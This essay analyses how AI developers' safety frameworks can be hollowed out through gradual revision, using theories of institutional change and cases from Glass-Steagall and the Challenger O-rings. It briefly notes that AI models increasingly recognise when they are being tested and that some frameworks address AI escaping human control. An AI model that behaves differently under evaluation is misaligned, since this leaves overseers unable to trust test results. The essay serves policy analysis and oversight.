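# Gradual institutional change and the weakening of AI developers' safety commitments

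## What AI developers promise about safety, and how a promise can weaken

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says when it would consider one of its models too dangerous to train or release, and what it would do in that case. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Nine other developers have published similar frameworks. These frameworks address catastrophic dangers, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control.

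The companies wrote these documents themselves and can rewrite them, and some do so often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

If a company drops a safety promise openly, people will notice. But it can reach much the same result over many revisions, without ever announcing a reversal, by adding clauses and exceptions, reading an old word in a new way, or moving a sentence to another document. This is called hollowing out, where the policy stays in place but its commitments lose their practical force. People disagree about whether this is happening or whether companies are simply correcting first drafts that they wrote with little information to guide them.

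### What a safety framework contains

The if-then commitment is at the core of most frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

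In Karnofsky's example, the commitment applies if a model could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

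A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the commitment. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. They cannot give amateurs a model and a laboratory and wait to see whether they produce a weapon, so they use stand-ins, most commonly sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is presumably some way from the threshold. A good score is weaker evidence that a model has reached it, because the model may have memorised similar answers. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act when results suggest that the threshold is near.

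METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025 and found nine recurring elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
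| Evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve developers' frameworks contain a passage on revising the framework, and eight contain one on halting development, but the strength of the wording varies a great deal. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from older hazardous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and marked down phrases like "we may consider". The median score was 18% and the highest 34%. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

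In *Silent Revision*, a study of how these documents change, Zhu (2026) defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu counts a revision as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how binding the wording is, what has to be disclosed, or what follows from a bad result. A company can therefore keep the word "must" and still weaken a commitment by changing any of the other five elements.

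### Where the frameworks came from

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from METR, then named ARC Evals, which consulted several parties on it during 2023. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September of that year. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later, says that a good policy covers the dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections a developer needs, the evaluations that give early warning, the response if protections fall behind (a pause, if necessary), and accountability. Accountability includes a safeguard against changing the policy in a "rushed or opaque way".

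The same page makes an early case for what is now called a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards, or put conditions on them, because of what rivals do. If careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, the world may be no safer. ARC Evals therefore suggested from the start that a developer might reserve the right to continue scaling in some scenarios, once it had exhausted other ways of reducing the danger from its rivals. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and its scaling was no longer safe.

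ARC Evals also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It edited that passage a month after publication because readers worried that the original wording seemed to present such commitments as a good substitute. It added a dated note with the reason and a link to the original, which makes this revision easier to follow than most in the field.

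Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The company placed its 2023 models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy, and it required much stricter security and testing. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but committed to doing so before any model reached level 3. It also committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic described this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

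The practice spread through diplomacy. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a press release from the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May, lists sixteen companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains the full text. The signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. A single paragraph says that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and commits them to explain any changes publicly, with reasons.

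Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of these have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from late 2025, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. It is harder to tell how well the twelve keep to their frameworks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found few outside assessments of compliance, because most frameworks are recent, companies release little information, and no standard external audit exists.

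### Who may change them

In the study of institutions, a veto point is a person or body that must consent to a change. The passages METR collected on how developers update their safety policies show few veto points. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also promised to publish each new version before it takes effect and to log the differences. Magic, a small developer of coding models, requires board approval to raise its threshold, with advice from outside experts. At G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, a governance board proposes changes and an executive committee approves them.

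Other companies have looser arrangements. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the company's standard decision-making. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates, and the company publishes them "where appropriate". Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI say that they will or may update their frameworks, but don't name anyone who must agree. Outsiders sometimes advise, but none of these passages requires an outsider's consent for a change. California law now requires large developers to justify material changes publicly, and the European Union's code of practice requires a changelog from its signatories, but the company still makes the decision.

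### Four ways to change one sentence

Political scientists distinguish four kinds of gradual change in rules, using terms that come mainly from Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. To see how they differ, suppose a developer has written, "We will not release a model that fails test T."

Displacement means openly removing a rule and replacing it with another. For example, a developer deletes a safety promise and commits instead to publishing a risk report on every model.

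Layering changes how an old rule works by adding new rules beside or on top of it. For example, a later version keeps the sentence about T but adds that a committee may approve a release on other evidence, or that the rule no longer applies if a rival already sells a comparable model.

In conversion, the developer keeps a rule's wording but reinterprets it to serve a new purpose. For example, it might decide that a preview for ten thousand paying customers is not a "release", or that a model "fails" only if it fails with every safeguard switched on.

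Drift happens when circumstances change and nobody updates the rule, so it requires no decision. For example, T might be a list of questions for a chatbot, while the models of three years later work unsupervised for hours and the danger lies in actions that T does not measure. Models may also get better at recognising tests. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and it makes a pass on T weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

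A redline, a marked-up copy showing every textual difference between two versions, reveals displacement and layering but not conversion or drift, which leave the words unchanged. The kind of change doesn't determine whether a rule becomes stricter or weaker. A developer could make a rule stricter by adding a layered clause that requires an outside auditor to confirm the result of T, or by reinterpreting "release" to include use by its own staff.

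### Text, practice and correction

Suppose the next version replaces "we will not release" with "we may decide not to release". Anyone who compares the two versions can see that the text is weaker. But the company may still hold back every model that fails T, in which case its practice hasn't changed. Stelling and colleagues make this point about their own scores, noting that a developer might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document.

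Practice can also weaken while the text stays the same. Staff may run T in a hurry, on an unfinished model, or after the launch. Sociologists call this decoupling, a gap between the formal rules an organisation displays and what it does. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Comparing versions of the text won't reveal such a gap, so finding one takes inside access, an audit or an incident.

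A correction is a revision that fixes a mistaken rule. Suppose T turns out to measure recall of textbook chemistry, and harmless models keep failing it. The developer replaces T with a better test and releases some models that the old rule would have stopped. The text has become more permissive, but the public is no worse protected. Magic planned for something like this by reserving the right to raise its threshold if public evidence showed that more capable models could spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether the old rule was mistaken, so the developer has to give its reason and evidence. Without them, as Stelling and colleagues observe, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. Even a published reason may not settle the question, because a company under commercial pressure can usually find a respectable one.

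### Learning or hollowing out

From the start, developers have described revising their safety policies as learning. Anthropic introduced its first policy as "our current best guess" and predicted that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". At the Seoul summit, OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that releasing policies early and iterating on them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

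There is a serious case for letting developers revise their safety rules. They wrote the rules for abilities that no model yet had, and relied on tests that hardly anyone had tried. If they had waited until they could get the rules right, they would have had none. And a company that expected to be held to its first draft forever would have had good reason to promise very little.

Those who suspect that safety commitments are being hollowed out point first to the fact that the company that gains from a release also decides whether the rule against it was a mistake. Each change may be small and come with a plausible reason, yet together the changes may leave a promise that no longer stops anything. Mahoney and Thelen argue more generally that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as abrupt ones. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grants in its critical scorecard, *AI Safety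 Index Summer 2026* (2026), that companies have published fuller frameworks, but finds that these "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Zhu holds that a standard open to unnoticed revision "is not a standard that anyone can be held to", and found that three-quarters of the changes traced between versions weakened or removed a commitment.

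Some of this disagreement is about what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between using a framework to help a company learn and using it to let outsiders hold the company to account. Loose wording suits a company that is still working out its methods, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the company kept its word. People can therefore agree on the facts of a revision and still disagree about whether it weakened the framework.

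If companies are learning, their changes should follow from what they found out, and some should make the rules stricter. If commitments are hollowing out, companies should mostly soften rules that are about to work against their interests, and they should be slower to announce those changes. Counting weakened clauses is not enough to distinguish the two, because honest learning would also loosen first drafts that were too strict across the board.

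## Theories of how institutions change from within

Political scientists long explained institutional change mainly by outside shocks. In this view, an institution (a lasting set of rules that shapes how people behave) stayed much the same until a war or crisis broke it and something new replaced it. In the *Introduction* to *Beyond Continuity*, a volume of case studies on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen (2005) complained that many scholars lacked the tools to see slower change. Some understated it, and others treated all the change they saw as minor adjustment that kept the old system going. Streeck and Thelen listed types of gradual change, and the four types in the previous section come from that list. Mahoney and Thelen then tried to explain why one type occurs rather than another.

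### Why rules change without a shock

Their explanation starts from power. Any important rule benefits some people more than others. Those who do badly under it keep looking for chances to change it, so the rule stays stable only if those who do well keep defending it.

The openings for change come from ambiguity, which Mahoney and Thelen regard as permanent, even in carefully written rules. No rule can cover every case, and the people who write it cannot foresee the situations in which others will use it. Franklin Roosevelt financed American Social Security through workers' contributions partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly, but decades later the same provision protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. Rules also rest on unwritten shared understandings, which can change while the text stays the same.

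Finally, the people who apply a rule often did not make it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created an equal employment commission that was weak more or less by design. Officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Mahoney and Thelen expect gradual change in these "soft spots" between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement.

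### Two variables and four predictions

In their model, the kind of change that occurs depends on how easily defenders of the existing rule can block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule. Defenders may be able to block a change because a single powerful actor can refuse it or because a proposal has to pass many veto points. Each combination favours one type of change and one type of person to bring it about.

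| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto points** | Layering, by subversives | Drift, by parasitic symbionts |
| **Weak veto points** | Displacement, by insurrectionaries | Conversion, by opportunists |

Where veto points are strong and there is little discretion in applying a rule, opponents can neither remove the rule nor bend it, but they can often add to it. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but not from adding voluntary private pensions alongside them, which conservatives hoped would slowly shift the balance toward private provision. Mahoney and Thelen call people who work this way subversives, because they follow the rules of an institution they want to get rid of.

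Strong veto points combined with wide discretion favour drift. A veto can protect a rule's text, but it cannot force anyone to maintain the rule as circumstances change. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed dominant partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities. The typical agent of drift is the parasitic symbiont, who depends on an institution while acting against its purpose. In Kenya, fraudsters sold forged land documents to buyers who trusted such documents, and each successful fraud reduced the trust that further fraud depended on.

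If veto points are weak and the rule leaves no room for interpretation, its opponents have little reason to hide their aims. These opponents, called insurrectionaries, mobilise openly to replace the rule. If veto points are weak but the rule leaves wide discretion, opponents may not need to replace it. In 1981 a Socialist government in France passed laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to promote company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker. Such opportunists use whatever the institution allows and have no settled view on whether it should survive.

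Gradual institutional change does not require a plan. Mahoney and Thelen allow that it may be the by-product of a struggle in which no party wanted the result.

### Hacker's account of drift, and a rival table

The idea of drift comes largely from the political scientist Jacob Hacker's work on American social policy. According to Farrell's blog post *Layering and Drift* (2005), Hacker was arguing against a mistake made by some people on the left. They had concluded that programmes like Social Security were safe because abolishing a large programme is extremely hard in a system with so many veto points.

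Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that a programme can remain in law while protecting people from fewer of the risks they face. Jobs became less secure and families less stable from the 1970s on, but Congress did not adapt the programmes. Opponents of the welfare state could reduce its protection by blocking updates, without having to win a vote for cuts.

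His clearest case is a 1974 law on workplace benefits. One clause, which hardly anyone noticed at the time, exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily while the number of uninsured Americans rose. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the simpler example of the minimum wage. Congress has not tied it to inflation, so it loses value every year that Congress does nothing.

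Hacker's article also contains a table built on nearly the same two variables. Mahoney and Thelen say they adapted their table from a later version of Hacker's, but the two tables differ in every cell. For layering, Hacker relied on Eric Schickler, who had studied the US Congress and described reformers "adding new institutions rather than dismantling the old".

| Situation | Mahoney and Thelen | Hacker |
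|---|---|---|
| Strong veto points, little discretion | Layering | Drift |
| Strong veto points, much discretion | Drift | Conversion |
| Weak veto points, little discretion | Displacement | Layering |
| Weak veto points, much discretion | Conversion | Open revision |

Part of the disagreement is about what a veto can block. Mahoney and Thelen assume that people who can block a change to a rule can usually also block a new way of applying it, so they expect little conversion where vetoes are strong. Hacker thinks vetoes mostly stop formal changes, so someone who cannot get a rule amended will try to reinterpret it if its wording is loose enough.

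Hacker also differs from Mahoney and Thelen on layering. They treat it as what people do when they cannot change the old rule, but he points out that creating a new rule takes political strength too. American conservatives, for example, added tax breaks for private retirement accounts when they had gained enough power to pass laws but not enough to dismantle Social Security.

Hacker's second variable also covers more than discretion. In his table, a policy with organised supporters counts as hard to convert even if its wording is vague.

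### What follows for an AI developer

Neither table was made for companies, so applying them to an AI developer is an extrapolation. Most developers write, interpret and amend their own safety frameworks, so veto points are weak. Discretion is usually wide because thresholds depend on words like "meaningful" and "substantially", and the company's own staff decide whether a test result qualifies.

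In Mahoney and Thelen's table, this company falls under conversion. When a threshold stands in the way of a launch, the easiest response is to conclude that the model has not crossed it. If the framework is precise, for example because it names a test and a passing score, staff have less room to bend it, and the company can be expected to replace the rule openly. Layering should be rare, because a company that is free to delete an old rule does not need to keep it and add exceptions.

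The prediction changes if someone can make it harder for the company to delete a commitment. Mahoney and Thelen count informal means of blocking a change as vetoes, along with formal ones. Safety researchers might threaten to resign, trustees might object, and customers or journalists might punish a broken promise. A law requiring the company to justify its changes in public would further discourage deletion. These vetoes are much weaker than that of a second chamber of parliament, but they could be enough to make adding an exception more attractive than deleting a commitment. On this reading, a framework full of exceptions suggests that the company was worried about how others would react to a deletion.

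Hacker's table leads to a different conclusion from the same evidence. He would expect a company that can easily amend its policy to revise loose commitments openly and to layer new rules on top of commitments that are hard to reinterpret. A series of added clauses could therefore mean that the company faced no serious obstacle to amending its policy. Choosing between the two readings requires evidence about who objected or might have objected, which a comparison of policy texts cannot provide.

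One of Hacker's arguments does support the prediction of conversion. He imagines people who want to change a policy considering how easily they could get what they want within it and how hard it would be to replace. If the existing policy already lets them do as they like, they may leave it alone even when replacing it would be very easy. Similarly, a developer that can get past a threshold by reinterpreting it has no need to amend it, however easy amending it would be.

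Reputation has a similar effect, because it acts as a veto only on changes that people notice. Deleting a promise to pause makes headlines, but people probably won't notice if a developer decides that a limited preview does not count as a deployment, or keeps using a test that is no longer adequate for newer models.

Suppose the company answers its critics by requiring independent trustees to approve every amendment, and changes nothing else. This moves it up a row in both tables. Mahoney and Thelen would expect layering if the commitments are precise and drift if they are vague. With layering, the trustees may refuse to delete a sentence but accept a reasonable-looking exception to it. With drift, the company may never propose a replacement for an obsolete test, so the trustees have nothing to vote on.

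When commitments are vague, Hacker would expect conversion, because trustees vote on the wording but don't attend the meetings where staff decide what it means. Mahoney and Thelen would have little reason to disagree in this case. They rule out conversion under strong vetoes because they assume the veto covers how people apply a rule, and here it does not. On both accounts, only making the commitments harder to amend should shift the weakening to places where it is harder to see.

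Guarding every word of a framework would also get in the way of honest correction, and trustees who do so may end up protecting a test that no longer measures anything. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) reports that such drift is most likely where there are many binding veto points and rules do not update automatically. Drift does not require sabotage, because designing a new rule is hard even when everyone agrees, and busy people put it off.

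These forms of change can also follow one another. Hacker argues that drift, conversion and layering make a policy easier to alter or abolish later if they weaken its supporters or its ability to do its job. A company, for example, might interpret a threshold generously before one launch and again before the next. By the time someone proposes deleting the threshold, it might not have stopped anything for two years, leaving little reason to defend it.

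### Why a changelog leaves things out

Mahoney and Thelen's model concerns the form a change takes, not how a company presents it to the public. Two traditions in the sociology of organisations lead to different expectations about what the company will say.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with a known flaw, introduced the term "normalization of deviance". In the process Vaughan described, engineers see a result that differs from what they expected from the design. They analyse it, find grounds to accept it, and go ahead. When nothing terrible happens, the deviation they accepted becomes their baseline for judging the next one, which may be slightly larger. The engineers never believe that they are breaking a safety rule.

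The same thing could happen to a safety framework. A team shortens an evaluation to meet a deadline, and the release goes well. The shorter version becomes routine, and eventually somebody edits the framework to match, thinking of the change as housekeeping.

Vaughan's other concept, structural secrecy, describes how an organisation's structure keeps information from people without anyone hiding it. Work is divided among specialists, reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, and people in one department cannot judge what those in another tell them. At an AI developer, a policy specialist might write the changelog without realising that an engineer's new wording in a testing protocol has changed which models need the test.

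If omissions arise this way, the gaps in changelogs should follow the company's internal divisions. Changes that came from another team, sit in a technical appendix, or moved to a separate document should go unreported more often than changes by the people who write the changelog. Whether a change tightens or loosens the rules should matter much less.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the people they depend on expect to see them. A school needs the proper certificates and procedures to get money and trust, whether or not these improve its teaching. Following every procedure exactly would often interfere with the work, so the organisation keeps its procedures and its work separate, which is called decoupling, and avoids inspections that might reveal the gap.

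Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that an organisation facing conflicting demands can satisfy some with talk and others with action. Strong talk may even make the matching action less likely, because the people who wanted the action are already satisfied. Brunsson did not regard this as simple dishonesty, since an organisation under incompatible pressures may have no consistent way to behave.

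If a company treats its framework this way, its changelog is part of its talk. The changelog would be expected to announce new safeguards, even trivial ones, and to omit changes that would disappoint outsiders. Whether it omits a change should then depend on whether the change strengthens or weakens the company's commitments, even for two edits of the same size by the same team.

To test whether a company's changelog disproportionately omits changes that loosen the rules, researchers can compare the share of loosening changes it omits with the share of tightening changes it omits. Looking only at the omitted changes would be misleading, because if most changes in a revision loosen the rules, most of the omitted ones will too, even if the company omits changes at random. Even a large difference between the two shares would not prove that anyone meant to conceal something. Normalization of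 deviance produces some of the same difference, because staff who have got used to a looser practice may not think to record it as a change.

A company that is honestly correcting its mistakes has good reason to report especially the changes that loosen its safety commitments, since those are the ones it needs to defend, though it may still forget some. Structural secrecy is therefore compatible with honest learning, but a changelog that regularly leaves out such changes is harder to reconcile with it.

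Decoupling also has trouble explaining why a company would weaken its framework's text. If the framework is only for show, the company can ignore a strong promise and has no reason to soften it. A company that weakens the text presumably expects its own staff, the courts or the press to hold it to what the text says. Visible weakening is thus some evidence that the original framework had binding force.

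### Objections to the model

The political scientist Giovanni Capoccia offers the most developed criticism. In *When do institutions “bite”?*, he argues that theories of gradual change treat institutions as too malleable. If people can always reinterpret a rule, it is hard to see how rules constrain anyone. Capoccia argues that some institutions resist reinterpretation well, especially those whose central categories recur consistently across many connected laws and policies. Judges and officials hesitate to depart from a distinction that everyone around them uses because doing so puts their reputations at risk.

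Capoccia's example is West Germany's ban on political activity that threatens the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". The phrase appears in several articles of the 1949 constitution, and the Constitutional Court defined it in 1952. The rules on parties, free assembly and public employment all rest on the same distinction between legitimate and illegitimate politics. These rules have been enforced unevenly and have caused fierce controversy, especially over the political vetting of civil servants in the 1970s, but their core has hardly changed in more than sixty years.

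AI safety frameworks do not have this protection yet, because each company defines its own terms. A developer that narrows its definition of "deployment" contradicts only its own earlier definition. If laws, contracts and other developers' frameworks all used the same definition, a convenient reading would be easier to spot and more embarrassing to defend. Capoccia's argument therefore implies that conversion should be expected only in fields where key terms do not yet have settled definitions.

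Capoccia also emphasizes timing. Outsiders can force reform onto the agenda after a scandal, but whoever controls the date of the decision can wait until their attention fades. French politicians repeatedly called for tighter rules on executive pay in the 2000s but left the matter to industry committees, which let companies wait out each scandal without any substantial compulsory limits. An AI developer that promises to review its safety framework after an incident can also wait if it alone decides when the next version appears. Comparing versions of the framework would not reveal stricter rules that were never adopted.

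The categories also overlap. Galvin and Hacker reserve "drift" for cases in which neither the rules nor their interpretation change, but they concede that in practice it often overlaps with conversion. Mahoney and Thelen use the term less strictly, and one of their examples is workplace safety in the United States, where outcomes vary with how vigorously each administration enforces the law and how broadly officials read it. Scholars also disagree about whether drift must be intentional. Hacker and colleagues define it as deliberately holding a rule in place, whereas Galvin and Hacker include neglect. If a developer keeps using an old test for a new kind of model, one analyst could call it drift and another conversion, depending on whether anyone at the company discussed the matter.

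Vague categories make it easy to fit the model to events afterwards. Capoccia observes that discretion is hard to measure unless a rule sets a precise number, as a minimum wage does. An analyst who sees a company reinterpret a threshold may infer that discretion was wide, and then credit the model with predicting the reinterpretation. Having two opposite tables makes this worse, since almost any outcome agrees with one of them. A fair test would rate each framework's veto points and discretion before looking at how the company revised it.

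It is also unclear whether a safety framework counts as an institution. Capoccia notes that Streeck and Thelen's definition includes enforcement by a third party. Most frameworks have no such enforcer. Hacker's definition requires only relatively enduring rules that shape and constrain behaviour. A policy that has gone through nine versions in about three years is a borderline case even by that standard, whereas most of the examples used to develop the theory unfolded over decades.

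Gradual change can also make an institution stronger. Mahoney and Thelen open with the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Reforms limited its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. The chamber survived, gained legitimacy in some people's eyes, and became known for defending civil liberties. Mahoney and Thelen also use the term "mutualists" for people who break the letter of a rule to protect its purpose. Members of a safety team who ignore a badly drafted test and run a better one would be mutualists. The model's two variables help predict what form a change will take, but not whether it will help or harm the rule's purpose.

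Judging that requires deciding what the purpose was. Capoccia points out that scholars who disagree about an institution's inner logic will also disagree about whether a change transformed it or merely adapted it, and their dispute can become one about words. Safety frameworks are open to this kind of dispute because people already disagree about what they are for. A developer that replaces a commitment to pause with a published risk assessment has removed the framework's core if its purpose was to stop dangerous models, but may have improved it if its purpose was to let outsiders follow how the company manages risk.

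## Cases from banking, spaceflight and aviation

A central bank, a space agency and an aviation regulator each loosened a safeguard in small steps over several years, and their records are detailed enough to trace the changes almost decision by decision. Two of the cases ended in disaster, and the third ended with the safeguard's open repeal.

### The wall between banks and securities firms

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from the securities business in the United States. *Glass-Steagall Act Modernization?* (Jackson, 1996), a briefing for Congress, lists the Act's aims as keeping banks sound, preventing self-dealing and limiting speculation on the stock market. Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from having affiliates (sister companies) that were "engaged principally" in underwriting and dealing in securities. Underwriting means selling new issues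 to investors, and dealing means trading in existing ones.

The Act did not define "principally". The Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) describes how the Federal Reserve Board interpreted the word in 1987. If it meant "chiefly", an affiliate could earn up to half its revenue from securities that banks themselves could not handle. The Board chose a stricter reading, under which this business must not be "substantial". It judged that 5 to 10% of gross revenue was not substantial, and set the limit at 5% while it gained experience. It also allowed only a few types of security, such as short-term company debt and mortgage-backed bonds.

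The Board loosened the rule over the next nine years. In 1989 it let affiliates deal in all kinds of corporate bonds and shares, and then raised the limit to 10%. In 1993 it offered an alternative calculation that corrected for changes in interest rates. In 1996 it ruled that interest on most investment-grade debt would not count against the limit, and that December it raised the limit to 25%, starting in March 1997.

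The last increase, from 10% to 25%, tripled the restricted revenue an affiliate could earn for a given amount of other revenue, because the limit was a share of total revenue, including revenue from the restricted business. An affiliate with $90 million of other revenue could earn about $4.7 million from restricted securities under the 5% limit, $10 million under the 10% limit and $30 million under the 25% limit. Revenue from trading US government bonds counted as other revenue, so an affiliate could also make room for more restricted business by trading more of these bonds.

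The courts and the Board also removed or relaxed other safeguards. The Board had capped an affiliate's share of the market in each security at 5%, but a federal appeals court struck down the cap, ruling that Congress had worried about banks' solvency, not their market share. The Board had also imposed 28 "firewalls", rules on matters such as shared directors and loans to the affiliate's customers. The Board relaxed these rules at about the time it raised the revenue limit, according to FindLaw's *Removal of Three Section 20 Firewalls Enhances Opportunities for One-stop Shopping*.

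The Board acted openly, publishing its proposals and its reasons, and courts upheld its main orders in 1988 and 1990. The 1996 proposal drew 42 public comments, of which 34 were in favour and 26 came from banks and their trade groups. Congress knew as well. Jackson's briefing, updated that August, described the wall between the two industries as one that "seems to be crumbling".

The Board had a good case that it was learning from experience. Over nine years of supervision, it had found that revenue was a poor measure of how much business an affiliate did. Shares and riskier bonds earned higher fees than the securities it had first allowed, so an affiliate could approach the limit without doing more business. Brokerage commissions had also fallen by half or more, which reduced affiliates' other revenue. None of the opponents disputed this analysis. The Board also cited research suggesting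 that bank affiliates before 1933 had sold better bonds than independent firms had, which would mean that the Act rested partly on a mistake.

These arguments supported loosening the 10% limit, but not the choice of 25% as the new one. The Board based that figure mainly on the meaning of "substantial" and on a similar reading by New York State's banking regulator. Nine years earlier, the Board had treated anything above 10% as substantial. Securities firms objected that banks might now join with the country's largest investment banks, which Congress had meant to prevent. The Board doubted that those investment banks would meet even the new limit.

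Congress repealed section 20 in November 1999, and economists still disagree about whether ending the separation contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. The words "engaged principally" had stood since the 1930s, and only Congress could change them, but the Board could reinterpret them by its own decision. Hacker's table predicts conversion in this case, where vetoes were strong, whereas Mahoney and Thelen's predicts drift. An AI developer faces fewer obstacles than the Board did, since it can amend its rule as well as reinterpret it, and seldom has to defend its interpretation in court.

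### The space shuttle's O-rings

NASA required most of the shuttle's systems to be fail-safe, meaning the crew could still finish the mission safely after a failure. Each joint between the segments of the solid rocket boosters had two rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas, the second as a backup for the first. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed, which could cause the second ring to lose contact. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center asked for a redesign. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, disputed the seriousness of the problem, and the design stayed the same.

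The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* follows what happened next.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas erodes an O-ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | Managers do not mention it at the next flight's top-level review |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepts that the second ring is not a dependable backup | Headquarters waives the fail-safe requirement in March 1983 |
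| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | NASA approves the next flight, accepting that some erosion may occur |
| January 1985 | Gas gets past the first ring on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring never seals, and the second erodes | Marshall imposes a launch constraint, then waives it six times in a row |
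| December 1985 | Thiokol, at Marshall's request, asks to close the problem | Marshall's tracking system lists it as closed on 23 January 1986 |

The engineers had numbers to support these decisions. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. The ring that failed in April 1985 lost 0.171 inches. Marshall concluded that the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to expose a bad seal, and raised the pressure.

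Both organisations knew that this remedy could itself cause damage. The leak test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and jets of hot gas came through the holes. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% after an earlier increase in test pressure, and to 88% after the final increase. NASA kept the test because flying with an untested seal seemed worse.

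The officials who could grant exceptions were closely involved with the launch schedule. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed the 1983 waiver less than a week before a launch. Two NASA managers said its purpose was to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, both imposed the 1985 launch constraint and waived it. Mulloy told the commission that a constraint meant managers had to address the problem at each flight's review. In practice, they checked whether the latest damage fell within past experience, which grew with every flight.

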